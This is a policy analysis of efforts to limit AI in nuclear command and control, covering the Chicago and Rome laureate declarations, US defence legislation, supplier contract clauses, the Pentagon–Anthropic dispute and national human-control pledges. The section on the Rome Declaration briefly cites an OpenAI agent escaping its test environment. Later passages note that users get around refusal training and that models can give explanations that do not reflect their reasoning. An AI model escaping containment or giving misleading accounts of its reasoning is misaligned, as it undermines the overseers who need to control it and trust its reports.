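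Kimball's Arms Control Association is working with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network, a group of security experts, on a project about firebreaks. The network's *Firebreaks* outlines three stages. Specialists will draw up a menu of specific measures, the partners will test them in tabletop exercises set in the United States, and experts on other nuclear-armed states will then judge whether the measures could work there. Starting with the country that publishes the most makes sense, but officials in Moscow or Beijing may see the finished menu as an American product they had no part in designing.

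The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, pays for the firebreaks project. It also leads a group of private funders that committed about $10 million to nuclear research and training in April 2025. Later that year it gave $500,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, which announced the award in *FAS Receives $500k Grant On Emerging Disruptive Technologies* (2025). The money covers two years of work with a British-American think tank on technologies that might track mobile missile launchers and nuclear forces at sea.

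The Future of Life Institute has a larger part in the debate about AI and NC3. It funded both of the federation's workshops, supported the Normandy talks and co-wrote the framework. The federation states that its reports do not necessarily reflect its funders' views, and there is no sign that the institute dictated any findings. But a funder chooses which questions to fund meetings on, and agreement among projects with the same funder is weaker evidence of a wide consensus than agreement among projects with separate funders.

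Most of these organisations are American or European. The Strategic Foresight Group is Indian, but the talks it helped to run were for five states that do not include India or Pakistan. The framework would bring in the other nuclear-armed states only after the five had agreed. Chinese and Russian experts took part in the Normandy meetings, so private conversation with people from both countries was possible even in years when relations were bad. The meetings do not show whether independent groups in China, Russia or Pakistan can press their own governments in public.

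### Monitoring what governments do

Saalman's SIPRI comparison of the Chinese, Indian and American records is one example of monitoring. Indian diplomats would not discuss the subject, which shows how much this work depends on governments' willingness to publish or talk.

Comparing old and new versions of a published document can reveal a retreat. In the notes to his July 2026 speech, Kimball compared two versions of an American-led political declaration on military AI. The original 2023 draft asked governments to keep human control over every action critical to a decision on nuclear use, but the current version has no such sentence.

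Checking documents in this way takes few resources, but it cannot show whether a firebreak exists inside a military network. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to tell a standing group of experts regularly which AI tools they use in nuclear command and control and what precautions they have taken. In a September editorial, Kimball also called for independent audits. Auditors could discover things that comparing drafts cannot reveal, but only if governments gave them access.

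### From Chicago to Rome

Most of this work reaches only specialists, but two assemblies of Nobel laureates took the issue to a wider public. The first met at the University of Chicago from 14 to 16 July 2025, ending on the 80th anniversary of the first nuclear test. About 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts attended. According to UChicago News, the organisers were a group of laureates, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the university's Existential Risk Laboratory and the Pugwash Conferences, a movement of scientists against nuclear weapons. The participants wrote their declaration during the meeting and finished with little time to spare. The University of Chicago Magazine's *Life itself* quotes an admission that they could easily have ended without one.

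*The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) has one paragraph on AI. The rest covers nuclear testing, arms talks, missile defence, weapons in space and other long-standing concerns.

Pope Leo XIV then gave AI a much larger audience. He signed the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026 and presented it in person ten days later, as recorded in the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). An encyclical is one of the highest forms of Catholic teaching, and Leo addressed this one to everybody, not only to the world's 1.4 billion Catholics. Cusimano Love (2026), in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, sets out his three requirements for military AI:

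- People must be able to trace responsibility for a decision to a person and not blame the machine.
- The use of force must stay under effective and conscious human control.
- Countries must develop a shared international framework to restrain the technological arms race.

Leo also calls it an error to believe that security depends on nuclear deterrence. He argues more broadly that AI itself needs "disarming", by which he means freeing it from military, commercial and political competition for dominance.

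Cusimano Love argues that the Church can speak frankly about AI because, unlike the companies, it has none to sell. She is herself involved in the debate, as an adviser to the Holy See's mission to the United Nations and a board member of the Arms Control Association. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, took part in the presentation at the Vatican, but others in Silicon Valley said the Pope had no competence in the matter.

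The second assembly met from 14 to 16 July 2026. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) initiated it with the group behind the Chicago meeting. The Vatican hosted the first two days at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence, and the participants signed their declaration on Rome's Capitoline Hill on the third day, according to CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* (2026). The signatories included two members of The Elders, former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos and the Congolese doctor Denis Mukwege, according to the group's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026).

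More than 200 people came, including experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Clarke (2026), *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, in the Arms Control Association's magazine. Campaigners could speak to the suppliers directly, but attendance did not commit the companies to anything. Clarke also quotes a sentence from the organisers' preparatory papers about "an equally dangerous AI race". The same sentence is in the final declaration, so the organisers had settled at least some of the wording before anyone arrived.

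The declaration's formal title is *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), but most people call it the Rome Declaration. The table compares what the two assemblies requested.

| Subject | Chicago, July 2025 | Rome, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | "Meaningful and enhanced" control and oversight of nuclear command | Meaningful human control, with no automated system making the final launch decision |
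| International rules on AI in nuclear command | More dialogue among all states | A treaty prohibiting "reckless integration" |
| Time to decide | More time to judge information and the wisdom of using force | More time, lower alert levels and a move away from launch on warning |
| Extra safeguards | At least two people in any decision to use nuclear force | Fail-safe reviews and action against cyberattacks on nuclear command |
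| Disarmament | Practical steps now, with elimination as the only complete remedy | Negotiated elimination within an agreed timetable |
| AI development in general | Dialogue on its implications | A coordinated slowdown and limits on AI that improves itself |

The demand for a treaty is the biggest change, but the word "reckless" makes it much weaker. The declaration does not define the word, and no government will admit to being reckless. A treaty that also left it undefined could permit every use that campaigners want to stop, from AI-selected targets to chatbots in decision support, as long as a government called its own work careful. The vague wording must have made it easier for such a mixed assembly to agree, but someone would have to make it precise before diplomats could negotiate.

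The Rome participants also left out the most radical Chicago proposal, the requirement for two people. The Chicago text extends that rule from missile crews to "any decision", which would end the American President's sole authority. It would also protect against a leader who acts irrationally on accurate information, a danger that no limit on software can remove.

Fail-safe reviews are the most useful addition. A government would examine whether its safeguards against mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons still worked once AI was in the system. Nikita Gryazin, author of the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), wants governments to repeat these reviews as the technology changes. They would check whether anyone could corrupt the data, whether responsibility was still clear, and whether a person could interrupt the process. A government can begin one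 without waiting for its rivals, but if it keeps the results secret, other countries gain little reassurance.

Gryazin says a recent breach, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment, shows that assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough. He adds that it does not show that a language model could get into nuclear command systems.

Scientific authority has its limits too. A Nobel Prize in physics or medicine gets people a hearing, but it does not make them experts in machine learning, and a working inspection method would probably do more for a treaty than another list of distinguished signatures. During the Cold War, scientists also supplied tools that made agreements workable. Under the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so experts developed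 a detector that told them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that no comparable tools exist for AI and that AI researchers must help lead their development.

### Abolition or safer deterrence

The participants in Rome had different reasons for wanting a limit on AI, and accounts of the event differ accordingly. IPPNW's press release *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) begins with the complete elimination of nuclear weapons and presents AI as a growing danger on top of existing ones. Clarke begins with the proposed treaty on AI.

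IPPNW and the Pope treat keeping AI out of nuclear decisions as part of the case for getting rid of nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute's framework also describes an agreement among the five powers as a first step towards a world without them. The Institute for Security and Technology wants to lower the risk of war "whilst preserving effective nuclear deterrence". It aims to make the integration of AI safe and secure rather than prevent it.

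Many people take a position between seeking practical limits and insisting on total elimination. Karen Hallberg, the secretary general of Pugwash, helped to organise the Chicago assembly and called its proposals urgent and realistic. She added in Physics Today's *Nobel laureates issue declaration for the prevention of nuclear war* that only total elimination could prevent a catastrophe. Gryazin sees practical measures as a way to reduce the danger while disarmament talks are blocked.

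Abolitionists who join a campaign for safer command systems can ask for something a nuclear-armed government might grant, and they get a hearing from officials who would never attend a meeting about abolition. But success could make the arsenals look better managed and therefore more acceptable. Some officials from countries without nuclear weapons already object to the human-control principle for this reason.

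Supporters of deterrence who join the abolitionists gain allies among churches, doctors and laureates, who can keep attention on an issue after a think tank's grant has run out, but they may lose the military's cooperation. An officer from STRATCOM can attend a workshop on certifying software but can hardly endorse a declaration in favor of strengthening the norms of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the 2017 treaty that no nuclear-armed state has joined.

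The Rome participants held their coalition together by putting the AI proposals and the call for nuclear abolition in one document, but this made the document almost impossible for a nuclear-armed government to accept. It would be better to present the AI proposals separately, without asking anyone to give up the goal of abolition. A government that depends on deterrence has its own reasons to fear a false alarm, and it can order a fail-safe review without supporting abolition.

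### Votes and public opinion

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants new international law to keep human control over the use of force. It has shown how much support a campaign about military AI can win at the United Nations. Its news report, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, records that more than four-fifths of the UN's 193 members backed the General Assembly resolution. The coalition is still collecting signatures for a treaty.

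General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind governments, and a treaty binds only the countries that join it. Every member has one vote, whether or not it builds autonomous weapons. Kimball observes that the major military powers have generally resisted binding rules, while the United States and its allies have preferred voluntary guidelines. In a vote on AI in nuclear command, an even larger share of the votes would belong to countries without the weapons concerned. The 184 UN members that have no nuclear weapons could all vote for a limit without changing any command system. Large votes can still embarrass the states that hold out and give their domestic critics an argument.

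Public opinion might put pressure on nuclear-armed governments, at least in democracies. In February 2026, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on military AI. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79% wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Support was 81% among both Democrats and Republicans, an unusual level of agreement for a political question in the United States.

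Public support for limits may weaken if a rival is making progress on AI weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll that found 48% of Americans against developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% in favour, but opinion shifted when respondents considered that another country might be building them. Governments also cite rivals when they resist limits, so campaigners would need to persuade the public that a limit would bind the other side too, or that it would be worth having even if it didn't.

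These polls were about weapons in general. People who want a human to approve a drone strike would presumably want one to approve a nuclear launch, but almost nobody disputes that limit. The polls don't show what the public thinks about using AI in early warning or to prepare a president's list of options.

Researchers have surveyed British members of parliament and citizens about automated nuclear launch, to study threats rather than to measure approval. In experiments about a crisis with Russia, respondents found a nuclear threat more credible when an automated system would carry it out. This finding is awkward for campaigners because it suggests that a government might see some advantage in a widely condemned arrangement. The researchers call such a system extremely dangerous.

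### Tracing influence

The documents show advocates borrowing from governments more often than the reverse. A phrase or proposal would be good evidence of advocates' influence if it appeared first in an advocate's paper and then in an official document whose drafters had read that paper.

In 2024 the US Congress stated in law that AI must not compromise the principle that people take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The Washington workshops of 2025 and 2026 came later, so they cannot have caused this. The European Leadership Network quotes the law as the starting point for the firebreaks project, whose partners want to turn an abstract principle into specific measures. The wording about human control over actions "critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions also appeared in a British, French and American paper in 2022, more than two years before the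 Future of Life Institute's framework.

The framework may have influenced a UN resolution. In February 2025 its drafters asked the five nuclear-weapon states to publish their nuclear doctrines, including how AI relates to NC3. In December the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies and doctrines on human control of AI in those systems. The organisers of the Normandy talks had consulted the five states' disarmament ambassadors, so diplomats had a chance to hear the idea. But the two texts are worded differently, and publishing doctrine is an old and fairly obvious request in nuclear diplomacy. Only the timing and the resemblance suggest a link. The resolution's influence on later advocacy is better documented, because Kimball states in his notes that his proposal for regular reporting builds on it.

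Ideas have spread more visibly among advocates. The Rome Declaration credits Pope Leo for its call for an "unarmed and disarming peace". It also ends almost exactly as the Chicago declaration does, with the same appeal from Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein and the same warning about future generations.

The Rome participants also asked for a coordinated slowdown in AI development. Thirteen days later, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI research. Clarke reports both appeals but does not claim that the first led to the second. The developers had their own reason to act, since they believed they might be close to automating their research.

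Private influence is even harder to trace. If an official hears about automation bias at a workshop and later asks a contractor a tougher question, the official is unlikely to record where the question came from.

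## National laws, legislative oversight and supplier contracts

A legislature can turn a campaigner's request into a legal duty. The US Congress usually does this through the National Defense Authorization Act, a yearly law that sets Pentagon policy and authorises programmes, while separate appropriations acts provide the money. Each chamber writes its own version of the authorization act, negotiators merge the two, and the President signs the result.

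### Four tools and one example

Suppose STRATCOM wanted to buy the kind of software Hays has in mind. After a warning of attack, the tool would read the assessment, rank three strike options and predict how Russia would respond to each. The President would still choose, and crews would carry out the order.

The mildest step Congress could take is to declare that humans must stay in control of nuclear weapons. A senator could quote the declaration at a hearing, but it would not require officials to do anything. U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM) would still buy AI software to advise the President, and its lawyers would argue that the decision remains his.

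Under a reporting duty, Congress would learn that the tool existed, though the duty would not delay its use. STRATCOM might have to inform the armed services committees every six months which model it used, how it had tested it and what had gone wrong. Members could then question the commander in closed session or cut his budget the following year. Such reports are more valuable in nuclear operations than elsewhere because secrecy makes the press unlikely to discover the tool.

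Under a certification requirement, STRATCOM could not use the tool until a named official certified that it met a set standard. A well-made tool would pass if the standard required only reliable performance in exercises. It would probably fail if officials had to be able to check each recommendation against independent evidence before acting on it. After a software update, STRATCOM might be running a version that the official had not certified.

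A ban on spending would stop the project altogether. The US Constitution allows the government to take money from the Treasury only when Congress has appropriated it, and officials who knowingly spend against a prohibition risk prosecution. Contracting officers also have time to get legal advice, because they decide whether to buy software years before any crisis. There would be no time to go to court in the ten minutes between a warning and a launch order. However, the ban would be difficult to draft. A ban on Pentagon spending would not cover the CIA or the Energy Department's weapons laboratories, and a ban on "autonomous weapons" might not cover the tool, because it does not fire anything.

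All of this depends on the executive obeying the law. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the Trump administration has denied that Congress can limit its power through some recent defence provisions, and has refused to follow others. The article argues that Congress cannot legally force a disobedient administration to comply and has to fall back on appropriations, oversight and even impeachment. That is a good reason to prefer limits that work through funding.

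### Section 1638 and the bill of 2023

Congress passed section 1638 in December 2024, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. In AGORA's database of AI laws, the entry *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* gives the heading as "Sense of Congress", which means an expression of opinion. According to *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025), by the law firm K&L Gates, Congress welcomes AI's potential help with strategic communications and weapons modelling in one part of the section, and advises particular care with the risks.

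The other part is a statement of US policy. According to the wording in Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and the section names three places where it might do so:

- the functioning of weapons systems;
- the validation of messages from command authorities;
- the principle that people must take positive action to carry out the President's decisions on nuclear use.

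The policy statement requires no report or certificate and sets no penalty or spending limit. It also requires human action only in carrying out a decision, so section 1638 would not cover the example tool, which would be used before the President decides. The Biden administration's 2022 promise was broader because it also covered actions critical to informing the President. Congress did not write that part into law, so a later president could drop it.

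Some advocates have described the section as stronger than it is. The Center for AI Policy describes it as directing that nuclear weapons "must remain under meaningful human control", but the policy uses "should" rather than "must" and does not mention meaningful control. The campaign group Encode writes in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the measure keeps final authorisation firmly in human hands. Its further claim, that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications, is better supported.

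Encode also claims to have helped develop key parts of the section with staff of the House and Senate armed services committees. If so, campaigners influenced this law more directly than they appear to have influenced most official texts on the subject, although the Pentagon gives up nothing under the resulting provision.

More than a year and a half earlier, U.S. Senator Edward Markey had asked for much more. His *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) would have prohibited federal spending to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system that was not under meaningful human control. Common Dreams quotes another passage that would also have extended the ban to systems that "select or engage targets" for a nuclear launch. Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders backed the bill in the Senate. Three members of the House, including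 Republican Ken Buck, introduced a companion bill.

The bill's wording on selecting targets comes close to covering the example tool, because any strike option includes a list of targets. A supporter of the bill could argue that a president who picks from a machine's list with five minutes left has no meaningful control. The Pentagon would reply that software that produces a list is not a weapons system, and that the President's choice is the control the bill requires. The Pentagon would probably win, so even this bill, a real spending ban, might not have stopped the tool.

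Congress never had to settle the point, because both versions of the 2023 bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. ProPublica's record shows no major action on the Senate version after 1 May 2023, when the Senate received it and referred it to the Armed Services Committee. The House version also went to committee and was still pending there in LegiScan's *US HB2894*. Congress passed Section 1638 but not this bill, which would have affected the budget.

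### What Congress did next

President Trump signed the act for fiscal 2026 on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The provisions LawAI considers most important include a steering committee on the future of AI, a framework for assessing AI models, security requirements for the AI the Pentagon buys, and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. None of these is specifically about nuclear command, but the assessment framework could still affect the example tool if the Pentagon applied it to decision support in NC3.

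The bills for fiscal 2027 go further. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a text that would forbid using AI or autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Markey had the same aim in 2023, and it now has the support of the committee's Republican majority. If enacted, the text would be the first firm American statute setting the narrowest limit on AI in nuclear operations.

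This ban would also allow the example tool, which recommends a launch but does not decide on one. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had introduced a separate bill on 2 June that would also have banned the use of AI in targeting nuclear weapons, but the committee left that part out. Liang notes that the committee's text mostly follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and largely endorses the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons.

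The committee's broader rules might give Congress some control over the tool if lawyers agreed that they covered it. Systems would have to keep records of how they selected targets, allow a person to intervene, and pass tests under realistic conditions. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses. But the administration's budget request would cut funding for the office responsible for testing by two-thirds, according to Liang. Certification would offer little protection if the office lacked the staff to test systems properly.

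The House version does less. It instructs the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons and to consider many of the same issues. President Trump had already ordered a rewrite of that directive in a memorandum of 5 June, so the House version would mostly ask the Pentagon to take care with a rewrite that was already under way.

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced two bills in the same month. His office's *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military* describes one bill on human responsibility and another, written with the Republican Tom Cotton, on the skills that troops may lose as they come to depend on AI. The bill on skills is relevant to automation bias because it would make the Pentagon work out how its people can keep their independent judgement when AI fails or an enemy corrupts it.

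The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would cover the example tool even though the bill never mentions nuclear weapons, because its general duties apply to any "artificial intelligence capability" the Pentagon operates. STRATCOM would have to give operators enough information about the tool's logic to understand and oversee it, train them to work without it, and let them report concerns about it without fear of reprisal.

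Under the bill's strongest provision, the Pentagon could not field weapons that can select and attack targets without human supervision until the head of its testing office had certified them, after a trial in which a separate team tried to deceive or disrupt them. The provision would not cover decision-support tools, such as software that advised the President to destroy a city. The twice-yearly reports to Congress would have to list autonomous weapons but not these tools, although they would also have to describe what the Pentagon was doing to comply with the act as a whole.

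The bill also requires less than its publicity suggests. In the announcement from Senator Mark Kelly's office, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who introduced similar legislation in the House, says it ensures that a human operator can "always oversee, override, or shut down" an autonomous weapon. The bill itself requires this only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". An engineer could cite either phrase to justify leaving out an inconvenient override.

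The reach of three other proposals depends on their definitions. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would forbid the Pentagon to use AI "to execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the summary in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, so it too would leave AI advice unrestricted. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), covers AI that recommends "targets or courses of action" for decisions on the use of force. That closely matches the example tool, but the bill applies only to AI that is part of a weapon system. Gillibrand's text, the U.S. Senate's *SAM AI Bill* (2026), comes closest to covering the tool. Its category of "high-consequence" uses expressly includes anything relating to NC3 and decision support in time-sensitive operations, although it leaves the formal designation to the Defense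 Secretary.

The table sets out what each measure would do about a tool that recommends nuclear response options.

| Measure | Nuclear rule | Effect on the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1638 (law since 2024) | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards | None |
| Markey's bill, 2023 (lapsed) | No federal money for autonomous nuclear launch or targeting without meaningful human control | Doubtful, because the tool may not count as a weapon |
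| Slotkin's bill | No AI to execute a launch | None |
| Gillibrand's bill | No AI in nuclear targeting | Would probably forbid it |
| Kelly's bill on human responsibility | None | General duties on design and training, but no certification |
| Senate committee text, fiscal 2027 | No AI in the decision to launch | None from the ban itself; possible duties on records and testing |
| House text, fiscal 2027 | None specified; the Pentagon updates its own policy | Whatever the Pentagon chooses |

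None of the 2027 provisions was law by late November 2026. The Senate committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026), and the full House passed its version in July by 216 to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). War on the Rocks reports that Senate Democrats then blocked their chamber's bill in protest at the war with Iran. The dispute was unrelated to nuclear AI, but it held up the launch ban too.

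Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take over in January 2027. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the act's prospects on 17 November as uncertain. Negotiators were still at work on 28 November (Huber, 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*). Kelly's two bills had not passed by November either (Frudd, 2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in January lapses, as Markey's did.

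### Other parliaments and the fairness objection

The British Prime Minister and the French President decide on nuclear use without asking their parliaments. Both parliaments vote on defence budgets, so in principle they could refuse money for an AI tool, as Congress could. But a British government usually has a majority in the House of Commons and can defeat amendments it opposes. The French parliament approves a multi-year military programme, which gives it a say over the size of the nuclear budget but little over the software in a command post.

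In December 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems urged the British government to lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. This ban would be broader than anything in the American bills, but a committee can only recommend. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists British and French commitments to human control. These all come from documents that governments wrote or endorsed, and a government can revise its own policy without a vote.

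Elsewhere, legislatures have little or no independent control over nuclear policy. China's National People's Congress does not reject proposals from the Communist Party leadership, and Russia's parliament does not challenge the President on nuclear weapons. India's government described its nuclear command in a statement, not an act of parliament. Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons, which makes it hard for the Knesset to debate publicly how the country controls them.

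A national law can also call for automatic nuclear strikes instead of restricting them. In September 2022, North Korea's parliament adopted a law that calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. "Automatic" may refer to orders given to officers in advance rather than to a machine, and outsiders cannot tell which. The law is not evidence of an AI launch system, but no North Korean legislator could demand that the government rule one out.

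Domestic limits are therefore most likely in countries where legislators, journalists and courts can hold a government to them. Opponents can call this unfair, because the United States would restrict itself while Russia and China secretly did as they liked. American legislators who favour limits take this worry seriously. Coons and Reed (2026), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, begin the case for their bill by warning that China and Russia are adding AI to their forces at an accelerating pace.

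The objection is much weaker for some uses than for others. If software cannot give sound advice on nuclear options in a few minutes, the United States loses nothing by refusing to buy it, even if Russia buys something similar. Cyber defence is different, because a country that gave it up might lose contact with its forces while its rival did not. The fairness objection therefore supports a narrow unilateral ban better than it supports having no ban. A narrow ban would still leave Americans exposed to a false alarm in another country's warning centre, which Congress cannot prevent by passing a law.

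### What a supplier can refuse

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' second workshop noted that governments built and controlled the first nuclear weapons, while private companies lead the development of AI. They wanted the leading AI companies to set voluntary red lines against the use of their models in nuclear launch authority. A company could go further than any current American law by refusing to let its models rank strike options.

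Suppliers usually restrict how their products are used through a usage policy, a published list of things customers may not do. Governments often negotiate their own terms, so the restriction has to be in the contract as well. It also has to bind any defence firm that builds the model into a larger system, or the government could avoid the restriction by buying the finished system from that firm. A useful clause would name the prohibited function. "No generating, ranking or recommending options for nuclear use" would cover the example tool but still allow maintenance forecasts, and is clearer than "no use in nuclear weapons".

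Enforcing the clause is harder than writing it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can see how customers use it and can switch off access, but it may see nothing when the model runs on a classified military network. The company could train the model to refuse questions about nuclear strikes, but users often find ways around such training, and refusals might also block harmless war games or historical research.

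The Pentagon moved in January 2026 to remove restrictions of this kind. Liang reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to let the department put their models to "any lawful use". Such a clause leaves the law as the only limit. Section 1638 does not prohibit software that recommends nuclear options, so a supplier that accepted the clause would have no contractual ground to object to that use. The Senate's proposed launch ban would not change this. But if Congress adopted Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting, every contract with an "any lawful use" clause would exclude that use without any company having to ask.

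The AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed two safeguards, one against fully autonomous weapons and the other against mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions. In *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, an opinion article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Getto (2026) writes that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered its model, Claude, removed from all military systems.

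Neither safeguard was specifically about nuclear weapons. A machine that launched missiles by itself would presumably count as a fully autonomous weapon, but a tool that advised the President would not. The dispute therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic or any other company would refuse to supply nuclear decision support. It does show that a supplier can refuse a Pentagon demand. Any company considering a nuclear clause in its contract would also have seen that the Pentagon is willing to punish such a refusal severely.

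The Pentagon also had alternatives. It had awarded contracts to several language model developers in 2025, as Getto notes, so one company's refusal would not necessarily leave it without a model. It could also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer has no practical way to take back a copy once it is on a military computer.

A promise a company makes in 2026 is also weak protection against a system that STRATCOM might install in the 2030s. Nuclear command equipment stays in service for decades, while a software contract may last a few years. The company may change its owners, chief executive or policy, or go out of business.

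There is still a reasonable case for company restrictions. Developers usually know more than their customers about how a model fails, and they can act at once, whereas Markey's bill never left committee. A company can also apply the same terms to every government it supplies, which no national parliament can do. By refusing a demand publicly, it can alert legislators who might otherwise have missed it. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the Senate committee's rules to the Anthropic dispute in its headline. Liang attributes the wave of bills more broadly to unease about the Pentagon's changes to its AI policy. Markey's launch ban predates both by three years, so the dispute probably hastened legislation that some members already wanted.

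Getto argues that the law should set these limits, rather than the Pentagon or Silicon Valley alone. He wants Congress to require human approval of lethal force, explanations that a commander can read before acting on an AI recommendation, and records that outsiders can audit. He would also keep AI entirely out of nuclear command and control, which is further than Kimball, Shanahan or the Future of Life Institute would go. The explanations would be a weaker safeguard than they seem, because a language model can produce a fluent justification that does not reflect how it reached its answer.

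Getto makes the stronger argument about who should decide. A company answers to its owners and cannot tell the public what it learns on a classified network. A company that may forbid a use the public opposes may also permit it, and voters cannot remove the company. But waiting for the law has a drawback, because the only statute in force does not cover the example tool. In the meantime, a supplier's refusal is useful even if it only makes the Pentagon spend a year finding a replacement.

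Congress could also combine legislation with supplier contracts by requiring every Pentagon AI contract to include a clause that forbids using the AI to recommend nuclear response options. The Pentagon could not avoid the clause by changing suppliers, and no company would have to risk losing business by being the only one to insist on it. The law would also need to allow suppliers to report breaches to the armed services committees, whose members can receive classified information.

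## Voluntary pledges by nuclear-armed states

A political pledge is a public commitment by a government, without legal force. A president can make one without asking a legislature, so pledges are about the only national limits available in countries like Russia and China, where no parliament will impose them. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised human control, but their promises differ a good deal, and several cover only the final decision.

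### How a promise without legal force can work

Pledges mostly take effect through the officials who turn policy into orders and equipment, and only if at least one of the officials involved wants to keep the promise. Suppose STRATCOM is writing requirements for software that would rank three strike options for the President. If the government has published a policy of keeping a human in the loop for everything critical to informing him, an officer who wants someone to check the ranking can cite it, and a colleague who wants to skip the check to save two minutes has to explain why the policy doesn't apply.

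A pledge also gives critics a standard for judging a government's conduct. Legislators can ask generals how they are keeping it, and other governments can ask the same at treaty conferences.

Rivals can match each other's pledges without negotiating, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons in 1991. That September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and the two countries took thousands of weapons out of deployment without a treaty. But they did not agree on inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not fully carried out its pledges.

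Governments can drop pledges as quickly as they make them. The Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, and Russia abandoned that promise in its 1993 military doctrine without needing anyone's consent. A pledge about software is even easier to abandon, because a government can change the program without withdrawing the pledge, and outsiders would not see the change. No government has publicly reported cancelling or redesigning an AI system because of its pledge, so the case for pledges rests mainly on what they might prevent.

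### What each government has promised

In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Britain made its own promise in its defence AI strategy of June 2022 and encouraged other nuclear powers to follow. Two months later, in a joint paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Britain, France and the United States committed themselves to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". That October the Biden administration included a similar promise in its Nuclear Posture Review, the main statement of American nuclear policy.

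The table draws on the wording that the Arms Control Association has collected.

| State | Where the promise appears | Key words | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Posture review, October 2022; report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Informing and executing |
| Britain | Defence AI strategy, June 2022; joint paper, August 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Control of the weapons; the joint paper adds informing and executing |
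| France | Joint paper, August 2022, recalled in its 2026 NPT report | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on use | Informing and executing |
| Russia | Report to the 2026 NPT conference | Human judgment plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation) | Nuclear weapons in general |
| China | Joint statement with the United States, November 2024; white paper, November 2025 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision; the white paper adds weapons systems in general |
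| India | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions |
| Pakistan | Comment on a UN resolution; outcome of the 2024 Seoul summit | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision; the Seoul text adds informing and executing |
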